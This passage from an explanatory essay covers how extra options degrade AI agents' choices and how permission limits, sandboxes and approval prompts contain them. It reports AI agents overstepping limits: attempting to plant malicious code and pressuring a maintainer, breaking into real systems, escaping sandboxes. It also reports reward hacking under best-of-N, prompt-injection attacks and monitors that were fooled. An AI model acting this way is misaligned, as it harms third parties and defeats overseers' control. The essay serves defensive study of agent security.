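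Microsoft also suggests that the models may have trouble with long inputs. Its marketplace can't show whether length is the cause, because a longer list of businesses always means more text. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) separated the number of options from the length of the text in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. They gave models questions with one right answer among 5 to 160 candidates, and up to 640 in some tests. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5 percent of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5 percent with 160 and 49 percent with 640. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, fell from 85 percent with 5 candidates to 9 percent with 160.

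When the researchers added irrelevant text instead of candidates, Phi-4-mini lost at most 5.5 points on the same task. The comparison isn't quite fair because they added at most 7,520 tokens, while 160 diagnoses take up about 18,600. But accuracy also fell on a task where 160 candidates took up only about 1,400 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Any chooser that makes mistakes can be expected to do somewhat worse with more candidates, but the models also favoured candidates near the top of the list. With 160 diagnoses, three models took between 46 and 81 percent of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. When Lin and colleagues moved the right answer further down, the models became less likely to choose it over an earlier candidate they already favoured.

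Two changes to the procedure helped without removing any candidates. One was to split the list into small groups, have the model pick a winner from each, and repeat with the winners until one was left. The other was to shuffle the list several times and combine the model's answers. With 160 candidates, each change raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points but required more computation. A shopping agent might gain from the same methods, though it would first have to find out what each business offers.

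### Do people suffer from too much choice?

Microsoft calls its result a "paradox of choice", a phrase psychologists use for the idea that too many options can put people off choosing or leave them less satisfied. The best-known evidence is a study from 2000 by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a jam-tasting stall in a shop. When the stall displayed 24 kinds, 3 percent of the customers who tasted jam bought a jar, compared with 30 percent when it displayed six.

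Later studies often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was close to zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with more options. A later meta-analysis, *Choice overload*, used 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four factors that influence whether large selections are harmful: how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. Extra options therefore seem to harm people only in some circumstances.

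The comparison with agents is also loose, because the jam study measured whether people bought anything, while the marketplace measured whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

Changing the products on a list can harm shoppers even if the list stays the same length. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, modelled shoppers who give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. Such a shopper might choose a premium product over a basic one. An AI assistant might then replace the basic product with a mid-range one that suits the shopper better. The premium product now costs less than before, but its higher price stands out next to the mid-range one. Some shoppers then switch to the mid-range product and lose more in quality than they save, although the assistant ranked the products correctly. An agent that chose the product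 itself would avoid this mistake.

### The optimizer's curse

A longer list can lead to a worse choice even when the chooser reads every item equally carefully and has no habits of this kind. This can happen whenever the chooser makes some error in judging what the options are worth. Suppose a known option is worth 1 and every added option is worth 0. The chooser knows the first value exactly, but its estimate of each added option's value has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It picks the option that appears to be worth the most.

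Each added option has a 16 percent chance of an estimate above 1, so the chooser keeps the known option only if all n estimates fall below that:

expected true value = 0.841^n

This falls from 0.84 with one added option to 0.18 with ten. The estimates are right on average, but the chooser picks the highest one, which is likely to be an overestimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*. In their illustration, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have the same kind of error as above. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. Strictly speaking, the curse is this disappointment. The choice does no harm here, because the other two options were no better. An overestimate leads to a worse choice only if it displaces a better option, as it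 does when the known option is worth 1.

The repair is to discount uncertain estimates before comparing them. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends starting with a belief about what options of this kind are usually worth and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. If their true values have mean m and standard deviation s, and the error has standard deviation e, both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

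m + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and s = e = 1, this halves each noisy estimate. The known option has no error, so its value stays at 1, and an added option now needs a noisy estimate above 2 to beat it. The table shows the expected true value of the choice when the added options are all worth 0, as before, and when their true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Added options | All worth 0, no discount | All worth 0, halved | Values vary, no discount | Values vary, halved |
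|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Halving the estimates is the right correction when the values vary, and extra options then never lower the expected result. If all the added options are worth 0, halving is too mild, and a long enough list still does harm. A chooser who knew that the options didn't vary would set s to 0 and ignore their estimates. How well the correction works therefore depends on how well the chooser knows how much the options differ.

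With 100 varying options, halving every estimate makes no difference, because the best one still almost always beats the known option and the varying options stay in the same order. To choose better among uncertain options, the chooser has to discount some of them more than others.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar situation in practice. A language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions each round, and the system kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements, so most of the added options were worse than the one already in use. When rewrites were scored on 16 test questions, the measured advantage of the selected ones over the others in their round was off by an average of 5 points. Discounting reduced this error to 0.6 points.

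But over a whole run, none of the more careful rules that Hu and Tang tested did better than simply keeping the version with the higher score. One possible reason is that reusing the same questions already makes the current version harder to replace. If that version was chosen partly by luck, its score is too high, and later versions have to beat that score.

### Best-of-N

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Best-of-N* selection has the model write N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on examples or people's judgements to rate answers. In practice, the quality of the returned answer often rises with N at first and then falls, which could not happen if the scores were perfect.

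When values vary and every estimate is equally noisy, as in the last table, a higher estimate is still a sign of a better option, so the result keeps improving as the list grows. Quality falls only if the very highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers. This can easily happen, because a reward model is most reliable on typical answers, and a larger N produces more unusual ones.

Suppose that each answer is one of three kinds:

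- 50 percent are wrong and score 1.
- 49 percent are right and score 2.
- 1 percent are wrong but score 3, because of some feature that the reward model overrates.

Best-of-N returns a right answer if there is at least one and none of the third kind. The probability of this is:

0.99^N − 0.5^N

The chance that the selected answer is right rises from 49 percent with a single answer to 93 percent with six. It then falls to 85 percent with 16 answers, 37 percent with 100 and less than 1 percent with 512. The first few extra answers help mostly by making it more likely that at least one is right. After that, extra answers mainly raise the chance that the set includes a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

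Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise and then fall, as in the example, but it can also fall and then rise, or only rise or only fall. This makes the best N fairly easy to find, but their method needs the true quality of some sample answers, which may be expensive to get.

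Accuracy can fall sharply when a real reward model chooses from more answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question in three sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last two columns show the effect of their remedy.

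| Questions | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. The researchers train another network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The prediction is less accurate for answers unlike those, and the size of the error becomes the penalty. Because the penalty lowers some scores more than others, it can change which answer ranks first.

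The penalty network was trained only on school mathematics, but it also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical answer, worked better than combining it with the reward model's score.

### How far the damage depends on the score

A better reward model can prevent the fall in accuracy, at least over the range researchers have tested. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the model Phi-3-Mini wrote 8,192 answers to each school mathematics question. Accuracy was 5.6 percent lower than for a single answer when the smallest of four reward models chose among them, and 13.1 percent higher when the largest did.

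They also designed a way of choosing whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Instead of always returning the top answer, it makes an answer's chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so rare answers stay fairly rare even if they score very highly. In the three-kinds example, a threshold of 1 gives weights of 0, 1 and 2. With many answers, the probability of returning a right one is then:

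0.49 / (0.49 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 96 percent

This method beats best-of-N even when best-of-N uses six answers, its best setting. With the smallest reward model, the method turned a loss of 5.6 percent into a gain of 0.9 percent. With the largest, it gained 12.4 percent, slightly less than ordinary best-of-N, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Best-of-N may need less fixing than these results suggest, provided N is well chosen. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a method by how often its answer beats an ordinary one, which is closer to how people train and test reward models. They prove that, by this standard, best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method can be. Too large an N still makes the results worse, so they also propose a variant that limits how strongly selection can favour unlikely answers,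 and prove that its performance doesn't decay as N grows.

The right number of candidates also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a system that keeps generating solutions until one passes an imperfect check, such as a set of tests for a program. As the system continues, the chance that the next solution is right falls and the risk of accepting a wrong one rises. In the paper's calculations, the expected benefit peaked after very few attempts. When accepting a wrong solution did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts for almost every model was zero.

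### Finer actions and a wrong reward

Training an agent to maximize a reward is also a kind of selection, since it searches through possible behaviours for one that scores well. If the reward is wrong, giving the agent more actions gives it more ways to exploit the error. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in a traffic simulation by varying how precisely an agent could set its actions. With finer control, the true reward fell while the reward used in training stayed about the same, so a designer who watched only the training reward would have missed the problem.

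In these experiments, agents with larger neural networks also earned more training reward but less true reward, and the fall in true reward was sometimes sudden. Coarser actions can therefore protect against a wrong reward, just as a smaller N protects against a flawed score, but they also rule out good behaviour that needs precision.

Later work has looked for ways to keep the extra options while relying less on the reward. The penalties for best-of-N do this after training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes doing it during training, by giving less weight to rewards that are likely to be wrong.

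Whether a restriction helps depends on which behaviours it leaves available. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs and two wrong rewards. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Under the first wrong reward, best-of-N initially raises it to about 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as N grows, because selection concentrates on one overrated output. A search restricted to one family of policies can't move as far towards that output and ends at 0.60. Under the second wrong reward, the restricted search can easily reach the overrated output. The policy it rates highest scores 0.87 on the wrong reward but has a true reward of only 0.04.

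## Permission limits on deployed agents

A *permission limit* is a restriction, enforced outside the model, on what a deployed agent can do. It is meant to benefit the principal, and may only make things worse by the agent's own standard. Organisations that deploy AI agents want to prevent harmful actions without preventing useful ones. Similarly, restricting a search for high scores helps only if it excludes the options whose scores are too high.

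### A cap on a biased agent

Economists call this the *delegation problem*. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to choose differently and can only restrict the agent's choices. Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1977 and later in *On The Theory of Delegation*.

Suppose a company lets a department head set a project's budget. The right budget is between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the department head knows the right amount, but they always want to spend $0.2 million more. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the right one.

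With no limit, every budget is 0.2 too high and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. If the company leaves no choice at all, the best it can do is fix the budget at 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With a cap c between 0.2 and 1, the average loss is:

0.04 × (c − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers projects where the department head gets the budget they want, and the second covers projects where they want more than the cap allows. The sum is lowest at c = 0.8.

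| Rule | Company's average loss | Department head's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.040 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.072 |
| Budget fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

The company does better with a partial limit than with full freedom or no freedom. The limit only hurts the department head, judging by the budgets they wanted. More options can leave the company worse off because the department head makes the choice and the company judges it. A cap of 0.6 wipes out the gain, and a lower one is worse than no limit, so a principal who sees that an agent spends too much can still easily set the cap too low.

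Even the best cap sometimes hurts both sides. When the right budget is 1, the company and the department head would both prefer to spend more than the cap of 0.8. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points this out and adds that once the bias reaches 0.5, delegating a single decision of this kind has no value and the principal should allow only one action. The economist Kleiner notes that results like these have been used to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings for monopolies and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

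A principal often doesn't know how biased the agent is. Tanner (2018) showed in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* that if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors do disproportionate harm, setting a single cap for every agent is better than offering a choice of terms. Laussel and Long studied voters who don't know which policies a politician will favour. These voters do best when they set both a floor and a cap, with a wider gap between them when future conditions are more uncertain. An agent that works in unpredictable circumstances therefore needs more freedom, because it will know more that the principal couldn't have planned for.

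The best limit is sometimes a gap in the allowed options rather than a cap. A department head who hasn't looked into a project would ask for 0.7, the average right budget plus 0.2. If the company rules out budgets near 0.7 but allows lower and higher ones, guessing becomes less attractive and the department head has more reason to investigate. Ball and Gao (2024) found that such a gap can be worth having for this reason. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives another use for a gap, when the principal can't say how likely each situation is. The principal may allow a default action but nothing just above it, which stops the agent from taking slightly more than the default when little is needed.

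All these models treat the agent's bias as a steady preference. But an AI agent may do what its principal wants on almost every task and go badly wrong on a few, sometimes because it followed a stranger's instructions.

### Instructions from strangers

An agent that handles email or browses the web reads text that its user didn't write. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*. The agent receives these instructions in the same prompt as the user's request, so it may follow both. Advice to ignore unwanted options then helps little, because the attacker can influence which options the agent takes. An attacker may therefore gain a great deal from a tool that the user's task doesn't require.

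The traditional remedy in computer security is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents by allowing the tool calls essential to the task and blocking the rest. The harness has to refuse calls to the other tools, not just hide them.

If the harness fixes the permitted actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, nothing in that text can add to them. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark covering banking, travel, team messaging and office work, included a simple defence of this kind called the tool filter. A language model lists the tools that the user's request calls for, and the harness removes the others. An agent that only has to summarize email loses the tool for sending it. An agent that has to write to a colleague still needs that tool, so an attacker can try to change the recipient.

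CaMeL, a 2025 design, controls the data as well as the tools. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. Untrusted text can still supply a wrong fact, but it can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can stop private data from going to an unauthorized address.

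The drawback of this protection is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, reports that the system achieved reasonable task success only after the researchers had added full details of each tool's output format to the tool's description. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

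The permissions an agent needs for a task aren't always known at the start. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Their system, Progent, first allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Alice's account on Slack, a messaging service, so Progent's language model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. It later narrows the Slack permission to messages addressed to Alice. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. When the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

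A language model proposes these changes, so an attacker might fool it as well. A separate program therefore uses logic to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval, which the user can give case by case or in advance. Otherwise, the change takes effect at once.

The table sets each defence's effect on attacks beside its effect on the user's own tasks.

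| Defence | Successful attacks | Success at the user's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's tool filter | More than with Progent | Falls more than with Progent |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | Almost none | Comparable to no defence |
| Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained, with or without an attack |
| Progent with GPT-4o on ASB, another benchmark | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| Progent with Claude Sonnet 4 on AgentDojo | 6.8% → 0.5% | At most slightly lower without an attack, higher under attack |

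The CaMeL row is based on *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Shi and colleagues view CaMeL less favourably, listing a loss of task success among its drawbacks. They blame the tool filter's results on its coarseness, since it can only remove a whole tool or leave the attacker free to use it in any way.

Across the models tested, Progent raised both security and task success when the agent was under attack. This is probably because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons the user's task, whereas one that gets an error message can return to it. Without an attack, there is no diverted task to recover, so the limit can only leave task success unchanged or reduce it.

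These benchmarks use older models, and newer ones resist attacks much better by themselves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a different benchmark. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the success rate rose to between 5 and 6 percent. A rule that blocks a call doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, although attackers can look for a call that the rule allows.

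A limit on tool calls also does not stop an attack that works through the agent's words, such as a planted falsehood in a summary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) names this as a primary limitation of Progent, along with its dependence on correct and complete rules. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced successful attacks to zero.

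### Two cases of excess access

In July 2026, agents under test took harmful actions using access their testers had deliberately given them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

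AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker can do. A narrower permission would have been enough for downloads alone. If the agents could only have fetched files from approved sites, they could not have created accounts or contacted anyone, and the most serious actions would have been impossible. Restricting the agents to approved sites without also limiting them to fetching files might have failed, because GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, is also a common source of tools.

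AISI also found other causes. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, the monitoring was not designed to watch a test as it ran, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Better instructions might have helped, but they may well not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

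The other case involves access that nobody meant to give. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the terms used here, the prompts changed the displayed options while the option set still contained the whole internet. The false statement may even have made things worse, since the models' written reasoning often treated real systems as part of a simulation. (Anthropic at first accepted this as an honest mistake, but later concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary.)

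Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. That is hard to dispute, because all four depended on the connection. The intended permission was already narrow enough, but there was no check that the software enforced it.

Later models may need such limits less, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

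AISI and OpenAI both responded by restricting internet access. AISI used to allow it by default in its cyber tests, but now requires a justification for each decision to allow it. OpenAI went further for models still in training, saying it would no longer give its most advanced ones any internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

### When a limit earns more independence

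Restricting where an agent can act may let people supervise it less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could at first read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic says that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

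Anthropic then added a *sandbox*, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can run commands and change files in the project folder without asking, but it can't change files elsewhere and can reach only approved servers. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use.

This figure counts only interruptions, and it comes from the company that makes the product. It doesn't measure how much more work the agent finished or how many mistakes the sandbox stopped, but it does show how a smaller option set can leave an agent freer in practice. If the worst commands can't succeed, the user no longer has to judge every one. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to databases, where a read-only agent can be used much more widely than one that can also change live data.

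A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent that can read private files and contact any server could send those files to an attacker. If it can change files outside its folder, it could alter the system and get out of the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools and any connected MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so a user who wants to restrict them too has to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

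Approving a destination can also permit more than the owner intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The network filter allowed this because it checked only where the data was going. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the credentials issued for that session. Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything an agent can do there. For the same reason, a list containing GitHub might not have been enough in AISI's test.

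### What a limit can cost

The most obvious drawback of permission limits is that they can block legitimate work. An agent restricted to the tools that seemed necessary at the outset couldn't finish Alice's to-do list. When Shi and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its rules, it completed fewer tasks and let through more attacks than when it accepted every update, since updates can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. AISI lost more legitimate work after its incident, when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported only on 1 October that most testing could resume.

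A limit can also remove an action that matters only in an emergency. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Letting an agent stop and report a problem has very little downside for the principal, but someone who cuts rarely used actions might well remove that option, just as they might remove the action for using a staircase, which a player needs only a few times in a game.

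Claude Cowork had a milder version of this problem. Anthropic originally ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond or help find the fault. The company moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept running code inside it. Such a limit makes harm less likely but can also make it harder to detect, because the virtual machine hid the agent from the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect records afterwards, but they can't monitor the agent live in the same way.

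Finally, an agent may find a way around the limit. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. A limit may increase the pressure to do this if it leaves the agent no permitted way to reach its goal. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, although some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. A principal who removes an option should therefore check that the task is still possible, or that the agent can report that it isn't.

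### Removing an option or asking first

A simple rule for a single option is to compare what it is expected to cost with what it is expected to bring in. Let p be the chance that an agent misuses the option on a given task and H the harm when it does. Let q be the chance that a task needs the option and B the benefit of having it. Removing it is better than leaving it open if:

p × H > q × B

Suppose an office agent needs to email someone outside the company 200 times a month, and each email is worth 5 dollars. Once a month, on average, it sends something it shouldn't, which costs the company 20,000 dollars. Permission to email outsiders brings in 1,000 dollars a month and costs 20,000, so the company should remove it if the only alternative is to leave it unrestricted.

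The company could require a person to approve each email. If each review takes a dollar's worth of time, reviewing 201 requests a month costs $201, plus the harm from any harmful emails the reviewer misses. The company could also allow email only to known contacts. Suppose this would permit 190 of the 200 useful emails and prevent 98 percent of the harm. The table gives each policy's total monthly cost in dollars, counting lost benefits as a cost and assuming that reviewers never refuse a useful email.

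| Policy | Each useful email worth 5 | Each useful email worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the option open | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% of misuse | 2,201 | 2,201 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 99% of misuse | 401 | 401 |
| Allow known contacts only | 450 | 900 |
| Remove the option | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When each useful email is worth 5 dollars, requiring approval is better than removing the option only if the reviewer catches at least 96 percent of misuse. When each is worth 50, approval is much better than removal even with the less careful reviewer. In both columns, allowing email only to known contacts costs less than leaving the option open or removing it, as the cap did for the company with the department head, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

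The rule is hard to apply because p is usually very small and uncertain. With the lower value for useful emails, removing the option is better if misuse occurs more than once in 200,000 tasks. The company would need about 600,000 tasks without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than that. Attackers also change their methods, so even a long clean record may be a poor guide to next month's rate. The left side of the rule should also count only the harm that removal would prevent. If a blocked agent causes the same harm by another route half the time, removal prevents only half as much harm.

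How well approval works depends partly on how often the agent asks for it. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling Progent's requests for wider permissions. Refusing every request was the most secure automatic setting, while approving every request let through slightly more attacks. Having a person review the initial rules and each request reduced successful attacks to zero. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of rule changes were requests for wider permissions, so the reviewer had few to consider. Even so, a participant in an experiment may be more careful than a busy user who has already approved dozens of requests that day.

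Software can take over some of the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to decide which commands may run. According to Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. In the email example, a reviewer that missed 17 percent of misuse would leave 3,400 dollars of harm a month. If each useful email is worth 5 dollars, that is more than three times the cost of removing the option. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer of protection within a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

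Both human and automated reviewers can be misled. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions that included sending out secret credentials. When Anthropic repeated the instructions 25 times, the agent complied 24 times. Asking the user for approval would have been a weak defence, because the user had passed on the instructions. A block on unapproved destinations would have stopped the transfer regardless of who requested it. Anthropic also found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Other checks Anthropic tested, including monitors that can block an action as it happens, would have caught the incident.

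Approval therefore suits actions that are valuable, fairly rare and easy for the reviewer to judge. Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a stricter boundary than Claude Code because office workers are less likely than programmers to understand the commands they would have to approve.

### Current official guidance

On 1 May 2026, Australia's cybersecurity centre, ASD's ACSC, led agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing advice on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends introducing agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks. It also advises organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. The announcement by the US agency CISA (2026) lists *privilege escalation*, in which a system gains permissions it shouldn't have,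 among the new risks. According to TechInformed, privilege is the first of the five risk areas in the guidance, followed by design, behaviour, structure and accountability.

On 12 November 2026, after the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, the same Australian centre, ASD's ACSC, published more specific advice for people who test agents. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends that they limit those permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown so that people can still stop a test if the agent can't or won't.

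The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Neither document is about agents in everyday use, which would often be useless without internet access. For these agents, the principal has to decide which sites, files and recipients a task requires, then try a few forbidden actions to confirm that the software blocks them.

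## What capability measures miss when options can hurt

A principal setting an agent's permission limits needs to know what the agent can do with the options it will have. Measures of this respond differently when the agent gains an option. A count of its options always rises. A measure that assumes the agent uses its options ideally can rise or stay the same. A test score can also fall, because it depends on the choices the agent actually makes.

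### Counting options

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank option sets by the freedom of choice they offer. They started from three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

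The only ranking that satisfies all three counts the options. Suppose one traveller can take the train or the bus, and another can take the car or the bicycle. The train alone offers as much freedom as the car alone, and adding the bus to both keeps them equal, so train and bus offer as much as car and bus. The bus alone also offers as much as the bicycle alone, and adding the car to both shows that car and bus offer as much as car and bicycle. The two travellers are therefore equally free. Three options offer more than two because train and bus offer more than the train alone, and this remains true when the bicycle is added to both.

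Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out that if a traveller already has a blue car, adding a red one increases the count as much as adding a train. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they later addressed this weakness with a separate measure of how similar the options are. A count of an agent's tools has the same weakness, since a second web search tool counts as much as the first. Even a count that ignored duplicates could not show that an extra option does harm. That is reasonable if freedom is valuable in itself, but it makes the count a poor guide to how well an agent will do.

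### Assuming ideal use

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

empowerment = max over p of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and S is what it observes afterwards. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between them, the number of bits of information S provides about A. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) over all choices of p, the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. If each action's result is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

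Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and define:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount factor, and V\* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would earn from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction rescales the result to the size of a single step's reward.

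Suppose a robot in a corridor has to enter a room and stay there, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one room to enter, the robot's POWER is 1/2. With two rooms, it is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. With three, it is 3/4.

Neither measure can fall when a single agent gains an action and its old actions work as before. The agent could give the new action zero probability and keep the same mutual information, so the maximum can't be lower. For POWER, the best policy for each goal is still available, so V\* can't fall for any goal, and neither can the average. This repeats the restaurant menu proof for every goal. The proof fails when others react to the option set, because a new option can then change what the old actions achieve.

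A real robot makes mistakes. Suppose that with two doors it picks at random one time in ten and otherwise finds the better room, but that adding a third door makes it pick at random half the time.

| | Two doors, two rooms | Third door to one of the same rooms | Third door to a third room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of doors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
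| Robot's actual average reward | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

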